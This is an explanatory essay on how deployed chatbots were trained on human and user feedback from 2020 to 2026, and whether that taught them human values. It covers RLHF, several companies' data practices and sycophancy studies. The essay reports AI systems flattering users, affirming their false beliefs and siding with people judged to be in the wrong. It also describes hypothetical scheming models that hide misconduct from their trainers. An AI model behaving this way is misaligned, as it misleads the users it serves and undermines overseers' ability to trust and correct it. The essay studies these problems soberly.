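# What deployed chatbots and assistants taught about value alignment, 2020 to 2026

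## The prediction that everyday assistants would teach machines human values

Value alignment means making an AI system act on what the people it serves value, rather than on a faulty stand-in for it. Until about 2020 it was mostly a subject for theorists. Then companies began to offer assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, that answer almost any request in ordinary language. The companies trained these assistants partly on people's judgments of their answers.

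Some AI researchers expected everyday assistants to help machines learn human values. They reasoned that companies would profit from assistants that understood what users wanted, and that users' reactions would provide evidence of what that was. Other researchers expected that a machine trained on people's reactions would become good at getting favourable reactions, whether or not it served anyone. Most of these forecasts predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the record from 2020 to 2026 is a fair test of them.

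### What value alignment asks for

The usual illustration is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that this included his food and family. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener applied the lesson to machines, warning that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has built much of his later work on that warning. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from about 2017, he complained that AI, economics and control theory give little help with the problem because they all study how to reach an objective and assume that somebody has already supplied the right one.

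In the TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) used "values" to mean whatever a person would prefer their life to be like, including everyday preferences such as which pizza to order as well as larger ones such as which career to choose.

Even this plain definition is ambiguous, because a person's approval, considered preferences and interests can differ. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. An enthusiastic answer may win his approval, meaning that he reacts favourably when he reads it. His considered preference is what he would want after learning the facts and thinking them over, and if he had seen the restaurant's accounts, that might have been a warning. His interests are what is actually good for him, and he could be wrong about those even after long thought. A product can easily record approval but can hardly ever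 record considered preferences or interests.

### How training on human judgments works

The standard method for training a language model on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a model that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. Developers have usually also trained this model on some examples of good answers. RLHF then proceeds in three steps.

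Developers begin by collecting people's judgments of a model's answers, such as which of two answers to the same request is better. Some judgments come from annotators, who are paid to compare or grade answers, usually under written guidelines. Others come from users of the product, who press a thumbs-up or choose between two answers on the screen. Only the users' judgments count as user feedback, and the hopeful prediction was about that feedback.

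Next, developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would judge an answer. It gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*), and developers adjust it until the scores match the choices people made, usually on this assumption:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will pick each one half the time. If answer A scores one point higher, it predicts that they will pick A about 73 percent of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88 percent. The formula doesn't account for whether people chose well. If judges tend to choose the longer or more confident answer, a good reward model will predict that tendency.

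In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too hard, this goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those that people judged, and somewhere outside that range there is strange text with a very high score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point. The quantity to maximise, averaged over the model's answers, is

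*r*(*y*) − β · log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))

where π(*y*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y*, π₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model would have given it, and β sets how strict the penalty is. With β at 0.1, making an answer a hundred times likelier than before costs about 0.46 points of reward, so the change pays only if the answer scores that much better than the alternatives.

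In the optimal solution to this problem, π(*y*) is proportional to π₀(*y*) · e^(*r*(*y*)/β). Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a warm answer or a blunt one, and judges pick the warm one 62 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of half a point. With β at 0.1, the optimal model gives the warm answer about 150 times as often as the blunt one. Real training stops short of the optimum but moves the model in the same direction. A slight majority among the judges becomes close to a fixed habit in the model, which is good if the majority was right.

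### The hopeful case

In *Provably Beneficial AI*, a talk given in January 2017, Russell listed among his reasons for optimism that "we need value alignment even for subintelligent systems in human environments". He added that there were "strong economic incentives" to provide it, and asked whether all errors in labelling photographs are equally serious. Confusing two breeds of dog harms nobody, but Google caused a scandal in 2015 when its photo service labelled Black people as gorillas. A company can therefore face a problem of values even with a product that nobody would call intelligent.

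Russell based a research plan on this. It was hard to work directly on controlling machines with human-level abilities because none existed, so he proposed that researchers practice on simpler systems, such as an intelligent personal assistant or a smart home. He also suggested using simulated environments where disasters could happen harmlessly.

Russell made the commercial argument with a story that he told for years. A domestic robot is looking after hungry children while their parents work late. The refrigerator is empty, so the robot cooks the family cat, because it has good information about the cat's nutritional value but none about its sentimental value. In the TED talk, Russell showed the resulting newspaper headline and said that one such incident would end the domestic-robot industry, which gave its makers a "huge incentive to get this right" long before machines became superintelligent.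 In the essay, he applied the same reasoning to personal digital assistants, which he thought would probably become a significant market before the end of the decade. He saw obvious benefits in an assistant that adapted quickly to the "complex and nuanced preferences of its owner".

In *Human Compatible*, a book on the control of AI, Russell (2019) developed the argument more fully. He argued that people will want machines that adapt to their users' preferences, because these can do far more than machines with fixed goals. They can ask permission, try something out to see whether the user likes it, and accept correction. He also argued that if one careless firm could ruin the market for all, companies have a motive to agree on safety standards and enforce them. He cited the Partnership on AI, a consortium of nearly all the leading technology companies, as a sign that this cooperation had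 started.

The book's second reason for optimism was the quantity of evidence. Billions of devices record what people do through cameras, keyboards and touch screens. Books, films and broadcasts largely show what people do and how it upsets others. Russell thought even a furnished room was informative, since people put vases in the middle of the table so they won't fall off. He did not suggest that a machine should take all this evidence at face value.

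Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the book for his *Alignment Newsletter*, illustrated the commercial incentive by saying he would pay a lot of money for an assistant that learned when he liked to hold meetings and then scheduled them by itself. In its guidelines for designing AI products, Microsoft similarly advised designers to personalise products by learning from users' actions over time, and to let users give feedback on their preferences during normal use.

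I would distrust the cat story a little, because the fault in it is so easy to catch. The parents discover it the same evening, nobody defends it, every newspaper prints it, and everyone knows which machine did it. An assistant that praises the plan for the friend's restaurant is harder to blame. Its user enjoys the answer, and when the money is gone two years later, the assistant is one cause among many. Russell's commercial argument is strong for faults that customers notice and resent, but makers have much less commercial reason to remove a fault that customers like.

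Two AI companies made a different case, that the main benefit of assistants would be what their makers learned from them. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, set the goal of a text assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless, and argued that researchers could already work towards one with existing large language models. The paper compared training a model to imitate good examples with training it to rank better answers above worse ones. Ranking did much better, and its advantage often grew with the size of the model. This gives some support to the view that people's comparisons carry information that examples alone do not, although these laboratory experiments did not test comparisons made by customers in a hurry.

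OpenAI expected to learn about safety by releasing its models. When it began selling access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020, it said that deploying powerful AI safely would be hard, and that watching customers use the model would show which problems arise in practice. It also preferred to keep the model on its own servers, where it could respond to misuse more easily than if it had published the model for anyone to run. In November 2022 it introduced ChatGPT as a free research preview, saying it wanted to get users' feedback and learn the system's strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI called this approach iterative deployment. The reasoning is that a company that releases gradually stronger systems makes its mistakes early, when they do less harm.

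### What the sceptics expected

Russell was among the sceptics too. The first chapter of *Human Compatible* discusses social media recommendation algorithms, which companies typically design to maximise clicks. Russell argued that such an algorithm can get more clicks not only by learning what each user likes but also by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict. People with extreme political views click more predictably, he argued, so an algorithm that pushes users towards the extremes gets more clicks in the long run.

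In the book, Russell blamed this mechanism for the resurgence of fascism, among other things, which is a much stronger claim than his argument supports. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he wrote more carefully that the effect may be contributing to polarisation and extremism in many countries. For assistants, the mechanism matters more than the size of its past effects. It requires a score that depends on what the user does later. A chatbot trained on ratings of single answers can't raise its score much by changing its users, but one trained to bring people back the next day can, much as the recommender can.

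The 2017 essay contains a warning that comes even closer to RLHF. Russell asked there whether value alignment could be achieved by having a human hand out rewards directly, and answered that it could not. People may be unable to put an accurate number on how good an outcome was. Worse, the person handing out rewards is part of the world that the machine acts on, so the machine can collect more reward by working on the person. Russell concluded that a machine should treat a reward as evidence of what its user prefers, and not as the thing to be maximised. RLHF follows that advice halfway. The reward model treats each judgment as a noisy piece of evidence, and then the training treats the reward model's score as the goal. (Russell's own proposal, an assistant that remains unsure of its user's goals, is a different design.)

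Russell also had doubts about the companies. *Human Compatible* follows its reasons for optimism with reasons for caution, chiefly the race to build self-driving cars, in which competition had made careful engineering seem less important than impressive demonstrations and early release. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) repeats that failures would damage whole industries and that this favours strict standards. Yet it also warns that, without a theory of how AI systems fit into society, only the market is left to sort good systems from bad, and that this is unlikely to work. Russell cited network effects, which keep people on a product because others use it, and costs that fall on outsiders. The two positions are compatible, because an industry may agree on standards to prevent a scandal such as a robot cooking the family cat and still compete in areas that attract no news coverage.

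Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI and one of the inventors of modern RLHF, generalized the worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning would increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", and that a slow catastrophe could follow. It is easier to measure whether someone has been persuaded than whether they now understand the matter better, and easier to ask people how satisfied they are than to find out whether their lives are going well. Institutions have always had this problem, but a learning algorithm finds ways to raise the measured quantity much faster, and the quantity that is harder to measure falls behind.

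*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply on the same forum, restates the danger as the pursuit of easily measured goals well past the point where they match what people want. It expresses doubt that this is likely enough to worry about, but describes none of its objections as decisive. The disagreement is partly about whether people notice. If users can tell that an assistant's cheerful answers have stopped being useful, they complain or leave, and the measured quantity again matches what they want.

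The warning that best fits chatbots came from Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk analyst. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge candidates only by how they perform in an interview or a trial. Some are saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests, some are sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and some are schemers with plans of their own. All three kinds can do well in the trial because the child is too young to design one that tells them apart.

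The child stands for people training a model more capable than they are. They reward what looks useful to them, so a model that pursues approval for its own sake gets the same rewards as one that tries to help. Cotra gave the example of a financial advice model that gets approval when its customers make a lot of money. It might learn to recommend Ponzi schemes, which appear to pay very high returns until they collapse. People would notice some of these cases afterwards and penalize the model. Cotra thought it very unclear whether the model would then become honest or get better at hiding what it did.

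Cotra's idea of a sycophant is stronger than the sycophancy that people later complained of in chatbots, because her sycophant pursues a goal. The chatbots' sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the case calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A chatbot can do this without pursuing any goal, simply because flattering answers scored well in training. Cotra also reported the optimists' replies fairly. Some thought her analogy too human, since a model might act from something like habit and have no long-term goals. Others expected honesty to be the simplest policy for training to find, so that a model rewarded for honest answers where people can check them would also be honest where they can't. In a later interview, *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, she said it was an open question which kind of model training produces, and that researchers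 should settle it by experiment.

### The hopeful case as five premises

None of these authors stated the whole hopeful case, and Russell would have rejected part of it. The full case, assembled from what they said, depends on five premises.

1. Uptake: developers will train their assistants on users' reactions.
2. Evidence: those reactions show what users value.
3. Effect: training on them makes the assistants serve users better.
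4. Incentive: makers profit from aligned products.
5. Correction: faults show up in use, and makers repair them.

The sceptics also expected assistants to be widely used, and this worried them, because if ratings are bad evidence of human values, every additional rating used in training does additional harm.

Uptake would be false if developers had relied instead on annotators' judgments, their own written rules, or the judgments of other models. Users taught the assistants, in the sense of the prediction, only if their reactions changed what the models learned. Collecting thumbs-up clicks and occasionally looking at the totals would not be enough.

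A consistent gap between what users approve of and what they would want on reflection would count against the prediction. Random mistakes are less serious, because a large number of ratings will average them out. In Russell's chess example, the losing player did not want to lose, so a machine that read the losing move as a wish to lose would have misunderstood the player. But if most people like to hear that they are right, more ratings will only reinforce the reward model's bias toward agreeing with them. Evidence that the few users who rate responses differ from the many who do not would also count against the prediction.

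Whether training on user feedback improves a model has to be tested separately from whether the feedback is good evidence. A reward model fitted to good evidence can still have flaws that training exploits, and imperfect evidence can still be better than none. The test should compare a model trained on user feedback with the same model without that training, using a measure other than user feedback, such as the accuracy of its answers or how users fared after acting on them. If ratings rose while these measures fell, that would count against the premise. Higher ratings alone would not support it, because the training is designed to raise them.

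A company might give random groups of users two versions of its assistant and find that the more flattering one brings more people back the next day. If it keeps that version and earns more from it, then the less aligned assistant is the more profitable one, and the incentive premise fails in at least that case. If the company instead gave up the extra revenue, its users would benefit, but the premise would still have a problem, because something other than profit, perhaps conscience or fear of regulators, would have motivated the decision.

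Much of OpenAI's case rested on correcting assistants' faults. The clearest evidence that correction was failing would be a fault that persisted from one release to the next despite reports from users and researchers, or one discovered only after it had hurt people. Shah thought it plausible that developers could correct an assistant's mistakes about people's preferences as they came up, but it was not obvious to him that this would be enough. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by a writer otherwise quite positive about current models, grants that alignment would be comparatively easy if it required only training away faults that developers can readily detect. Flattery may not meet that condition, because the people best placed to report it enjoy it. Users do sometimes report it, as they did after the GPT-4o update of April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT's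 main model within days.

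## Whose judgments trained the assistants

The uptake premise concerns users' reactions, but users are only one of five sources of judgment that developers have used to train their assistants.

| Source | Who judges | What they see | What they have to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid annotators | Contractors, usually with written guidelines | Somebody else's request and several answers to it | Which answer best serves the person who asked |
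| Crowdworkers acting as users | People who take short online jobs | A conversation that they started for pay | Which of two replies is better |
| Real users | Anyone using the product | An answer to their own request | Whether to react at all, by clicking, choosing between answers or asking again |
| Written specifications | The developer's staff, in advance | Kinds of situation, before any answer exists | How the model should behave |
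| AI judges | A language model | A request, one or more answers and a written rule | Which answer follows the rule better |

A crowdworker who invents a tax problem to start a conversation has no stake in the answer, unlike a user who has the problem. But an annotator is paid to read the whole answer, which a user in a hurry may not do.

### Alexa's customers

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa learned from its customers years before ChatGPT existed, as Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019) described in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*. When Alexa misheard the band Imagine Dragons as "maj and dragons" and found no such artist, some customers repeated the request more clearly. Amazon could use the second request to learn what the customer had meant by the first, without paying anyone to write the correction.

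The engineers took three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and divided them into sessions, in which each request came within 45 seconds of the one before. A session counted as a failure if the customer cut Alexa off with a command such as "stop", or gave up after Alexa could not handle the request. Any other ending counted as a success. The engineers then estimated how often each request led to each other request, or to one of the two endings. For a request *s*, the system scored every possible replacement *t*:

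score(*t*) = N(*s*, *t*) · p(*t*)

Here N(*s*, *t*) is the average number of times that a customer who starts with *s* says *t* before the session ends, and p(*t*) is the probability that the session ends successfully right after *t*. The product is the probability that a session starting with *s* ends in success at *t*. Suppose Alexa transcribes the requests of 100 customers as "play maj and dragons". Of these customers, 40 give up and 60 try "play imagine dragons", and 57 of those 60 get their music. The replacement scores 0.57 and the original scores zero, so Alexa starts making the substitution silently. If the original request has the highest score, the system leaves it unchanged.

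In a live test against the unmodified system, the rewriting reduced the rate of failed requests by more than 30 percent. Rewrites that clearly helped outnumbered those that clearly hurt by 11.8 to 1. The system learned from customers, though Amazon still paid annotators to check samples every week.

The system mistakenly learned to turn a request for Lil Wayne's *Carter Five* into one for *Carter Four*. Ponnusamy and colleagues suspected that the original request had often failed for a while, so customers had asked for something similar instead, and the system treated what they had settled for as what they wanted. A later Amazon paper, *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), addressed a related problem. Once Alexa rewrites a request, the customer reacts to the rewrite, so the next round of training data partly reflects the system's own earlier rewrites.

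Alexa shows that large-scale uptake was possible, at least for tasks where users can quickly judge the result. A customer knows within seconds whether the right song is playing, but someone who asks a chatbot to explain a contract may not know for months whether the explanation was right.

### OpenAI's forty contractors

InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 and described in early 2022, set the pattern for chatbots. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that most of the requests used in training came from customers trying out earlier versions on a web page called the Playground. OpenAI told these customers in a recurring notice that it might train on what they typed. The researchers took at most 200 requests from any one customer.

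OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge the answers rather than having customers do it. It chose people who did well on a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted potentially harmful text. The contractors wrote example answers to some requests. For others, they tried to infer what the customer had wanted and then ranked four to nine answers. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so a small team could produce a lot of data. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 requests.

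InstructGPT's results persuaded much of the industry. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written introduction with examples.

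The judges in these comparisons were contractors too. To check that the model had not merely learned one team's tastes, OpenAI hired a second group that had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. The check was useful, but both groups came from the same staffing companies. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that a contractor reading a stranger's request could misjudge what the stranger wanted.

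Customers' requests were valuable because they showed OpenAI what people wanted help with, though it relied on contractors to show what good help looked like. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time. Researchers had built those collections largely from tasks that are easy to grade, such as classifying a text or answering a factual question. Such tasks made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.

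Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the preferences of their contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia and agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons. The researchers' own preferences also shaped the model through the instructions they gave the contractors. During training, for example, they told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The customers were also an unrepresentative sample, since OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

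### Anthropic's stand-ins

Anthropic tried to approximate real use by paying people to act as users. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers talked with a model about any task they liked. At each turn the model offered two replies, and the worker picked the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, workers tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and picked the *more* harmful of the two, which gave the researchers examples of what to train against. The researchers collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm.

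For about five weeks, the researchers also retrained their models roughly once a week and gave the new versions to the workers, so that new judgments covered the kinds of replies the latest model produced. Workers preferred the models trained this way. The process resembles what optimists imagined a product would do with its users, although Anthropic paid these workers.

Roughly 20 workers produced about 80 percent of the data. The researchers kept working with those who wrote interesting, varied conversations, because they expected good writers to be good judges, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' and found that they agreed only about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

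Some of that gap comes from carelessness about facts. Workers had been told that lying isn't helpful, yet they often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have caught with one click. Someone who needed the linked page would have noticed. This is an argument for using real users' judgments, at least where users soon find out that an answer is false.

### Meta's experiment with the public

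In August 2022 Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. Shuster, Xu and colleagues argued in *BlenderBot 3* (2022) that paying crowdworkers would not scale and that their conversations might not reflect what the public cared about. Visitors could give any message a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and after a thumbs-down they could choose a reason, such as "off topic", "nonsensical" or "rude".

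The members of the public who taught the bot were a mixed group. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed more than 227,000 conversations from the bot's first months. About 31 percent of users rated at least one message, but they rated only about 4.5 percent of the bot's messages in total. Roughly 30 percent of participants held conversations that the researchers classed as adversarial, meaning that a safety filter had flagged more than 5 percent of the messages. Some of these participants were testing the bot and others were abusive.

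People who behaved badly in conversation did not always give dishonest ratings, and Xu and colleagues thought much of the feedback from adversarial conversations was genuine. Still, Meta needed a defence against people who deliberately rewarded bad replies. The best methods used the rater's whole record as well as the individual rating. In an artificial test where half the users were trolls, ordinary training produced an error rate of 31 percent, and removing suspicious users and examples reduced it to 12 percent. Such filters may also remove honest users with unusual tastes, because they too disagree with the majority, and the error rate may not reflect this.

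Xu and colleagues then made an unusually direct comparison between users and paid raters. They trained reward models to tell good messages from bad, using different sets of ratings:

| Training data | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 94,428 user ratings | 80.7% |
| User ratings after removing unreliable users | 82.0% |
| 22,928 crowdworker ratings | 88.8% |
| Crowdworker ratings plus filtered user ratings | 89.2% |

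Paid ratings did much better, though there were fewer than a quarter as many, and adding the users' ratings to them gained only 0.4 points. But the test favoured the paid raters, because its correct answers were crowdworkers' judgments on messages where three of them had agreed. A user rating that was right about the user's own needs would count as an error if crowdworkers saw the message differently. Of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical, crowdworkers considered 53 percent good, but the users may well have known better because they had asked the questions.

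User ratings looked more useful when the researchers trained a small version of the chatbot. Using the ratings directly brought no significant gain. But fitting a reward model to them, and using it to label all the unrated messages too, raised the share of replies that Meta's main reward model scored as good from 83.3 to 89.5 percent. Training with the main reward model, which also used crowdworker ratings and safety data, raised it to 90.4 percent. User ratings alone produced only about a quarter as much improvement as the main reward model in word overlap with replies written by members of the laboratory. Users did not judge the new replies for either measure, so the BlenderBot results leave open how much of what the chatbot learned from the public was useful.

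### From GPT-4 to the first user rewards

ChatGPT reached a far larger public than Meta's experiment. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it said that it had used more human feedback to improve the model's behaviour, "including feedback submitted by ChatGPT users", but did not say how much. ChatGPT had been public for less than four months, and OpenAI also credited more than 50 outside experts and its own research for the improvement. It declined to publish details of GPT-4's training, citing competition and safety. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 was 40 percent more likely than its predecessor to give factual answers, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of that gain, if any, came from user feedback.

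For the assistants whose makers published their methods, the early gains came mainly from people paid to stand in for users. InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 models improved without any customer ratings. Relying on customers would have been hard, because the public won't use an assistant enough to help train it until it is tolerable.

Users' reactions later became an explicit part of the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) disclosed that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o had supplemented a primary reward signal with one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users also had some influence through A/B tests, in which OpenAI compared ratings, side-by-side choices and usage before deciding whether to release a version. In these tests users helped choose between finished models, which is a much coarser way of teaching than rewarding individual answers.

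In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model partly on users' heart emoji. They gave the emoji a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 and a helpfulness score based on annotators' judgments a weight of 0.7. They argued that annotators who follow a company's guidelines do not represent its users. By 2025, at least two large developers had tried what the uptake premise predicted, as a supplement to other people's judgments.

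### Written rules and AI judges

Meanwhile, developers had found a way to use fewer human judgments. In December 2022 Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI, which replaced human judgments of harm with a short list of written principles and a model that applied them. The model first answered a provocative request, then criticised its answer against a principle and rewrote it. Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle, and Anthropic trained a reward model on those choices, as it would have on crowdworkers' choices. Anthropic still used human comparisons for helpfulness.

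An AI judge is cheap, does not get bored and can apply a new rule the day someone writes it. It also does not have the tax problem or rash that a user is asking about. Because it has usually learned from human comparisons, it may repeat the habits of the annotators it replaces, including any preference for confident answers.

The rules have since grown from short lists into long public documents. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a statement of how its models should behave, in May 2024. A year later OpenAI said that when it chooses reward signals, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its assistant Claude, explaining at length why it wants Claude to behave as the document describes. According to Anthropic, Claude itself uses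 the document to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers.

A specification can protect users from a fault they enjoy. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, so a judge applying it faithfully would mark down a flattering answer however many people had clicked the thumbs-up. This approach might reflect users' considered preferences better than clicks do, but the developer decides what those preferences are. Users may persuade a company to revise its rules by complaining or leaving, though that process is slower and more political than the one the optimists described.

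### What the companies may use in 2026

All four of the largest consumer developers have reserved the right to train on ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows the company to train on chats from individual accounts unless the user opts out or uses a temporary chat. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI does not train on data from business customers or API users by default, so API customers, whose requests helped build InstructGPT, now have to opt in.

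Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users opted in. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reported that from September 25, 2025 the company would train on them unless users opted out. Under a separate rule for ratings, described in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company can store a whole conversation for up to five years if the user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It unlinks the feedback from the user's identity before using it, and may use it to train models.

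Google lets Gemini users choose whether their chats help improve its AI models. Human reviewers, including outside contractors, read a subset of chats and assess whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, according to a clause of Google's privacy notice reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. Users supply the conversations and paid reviewers judge the answers, a division of labour close to InstructGPT's.

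Meta gives its users less say. It announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train on people's exchanges with Meta AI in the European Union, where users could object to the use of their public posts. Naidu (2025) noted in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's December 2025 privacy policy also covers the feedback people give its AI. Briceño (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that users in the United States could not opt out of Meta's AI tool.

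These policies cover what the companies may do with a conversation, but they don't show that users' judgments shaped a model. A developer can use stored chats only as a source of realistic questions, discard the users' reactions, and have an annotator or an AI judge grade new answers. It can also use ratings only to find faults for its staff to fix. OpenAI has not disclosed the weight of the thumbs signal in the 2025 update. The consumer policies of all four companies omit how many ratings reach training, how the companies filter them, and how much weight they get relative to the judgments of annotators and AI judges. Meta's heart experiment is a rare case with published weights, and the users' share was the smaller one.

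## What a thumbs-up measures

However much weight developers gave users' ratings, an assistant could learn from them only what they contained. A thumbs-up directly records only approval in the moment. The evidence premise, that ratings contain what users value, therefore holds only if that approval tracks both users' considered preferences and their interests.

All three often agree, as when someone asks for a spreadsheet formula, pastes it in, sees the right total and clicks the thumbs-up.

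Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether two of her medicines are safe to take together. The assistant wrongly tells her that they are, in a clear and kind paragraph, and she gives the answer a thumbs-up. She would take the rating back if she learned that the drugs interact. She asked because she didn't know the answer, so her rating, though sincere, is no evidence that the assistant was right.

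A man shows the assistant a chapter of his novel, and it tells him, correctly, that the middle third is dull. He is hurt and clicks the thumbs-down. He may be grateful a month later, when he has rewritten the chapter, or he may not. Some people write for pleasure and would want encouragement however long they thought about it. If he is one of them, his thumbs-down matches his considered preference, and a developer that trains the assistant to criticise him anyway is putting its own view of his interests above his.

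A widow tells a chatbot that she should have made her husband see a doctor sooner. She may be right, but a reply listing survival rates by stage of diagnosis could be accurate and still be bad. If she gives a thumbs-up to a few sentences of comfort, the rating probably reflects both her considered preference and her interests. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) read discussions from the second half of 2025 on Reddit's ChatGPT forum for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. Many posters found the chatbot's flattery irritating or worse, but people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming answers. Compliance did not help everyone in distress, though. One poster with health anxiety had asked for figures on illness, got them without question, and felt worse.

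### When agreement is a fault

The widow's case is a problem for any definition of sycophancy that counts agreeable answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, avoided it by keeping to facts. They counted a model as sycophantic if it affirmed a user's belief regardless of whether the belief was correct. They asked each question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong belief attached ("I think the answer is X"), and looked for right answers that became wrong. The test is clean but covers only questions with a known answer.

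*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied flattery of a person's actions and self-image. A model can flatter someone in this way even while contradicting them. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they didn't, it has disagreed with them and told them what they hoped to hear.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), uses a definition that fits all these cases. It counts agreement as sycophantic only when it is inappropriate. In one example, a landlord ignored black mould until a tenant's daughter fell ill, and the tenant plans to open several accounts to destroy the landlord's ratings. Sympathy for the family is appropriate, and so is advice to post one honest review. Going along with the fake reviews is sycophantic, even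 if the two replies sound equally warm.

The drawback of this definition is that somebody has to decide what the context calls for. That is easy when a user says that vaccines cause autism and much harder when a user says that her sister behaved selfishly at the funeral. In the studies below, Reddit voters, researchers or an AI grader decide, and some of the disagreements between the studies come from that choice.

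### What crowdworkers preferred

Early evidence came from the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers made for its 2022 models. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) sampled 15,000 of these answer pairs and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the workers' choices from these features alone. It predicted 71.3 percent of choices correctly on pairs it had not seen, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

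Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped. With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that agreed with the user might win 56 times in 100 instead of 50. This is only a tendency, but training can enlarge it.

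The same researchers also tested whether people would choose a falsehood over its correction. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote requests in which a user stated one and asked for comment. Crowdworkers then chose between a reply that corrected the user, with an explanation, and a reply that agreed persuasively. The workers mostly chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. This was a hard test, because the workers could not look anything up and the persuasive replies were the best of 4,096 attempts.

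These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had no pride at stake. When they chose the false answer, it had convinced them. The woman with the two medicines can make the same mistake without vanity, and a more neutral judge who knew no more than she does would make it too. Presentation also affected the scores from the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2. It scored persuasive agreement above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45 percent of the time.

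Assistants were already adjusting their feedback to suit users in 2023. Sharma and colleagues asked five of them to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. Their comments on the same text were more favourable when the user claimed to have written it or to like it, and less favourable when the user said they disliked it.

### Advice about quarrels

Many people want to hear that they were right in an argument, though few want a wrong answer about medicine. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on personal advice. One of the tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent.

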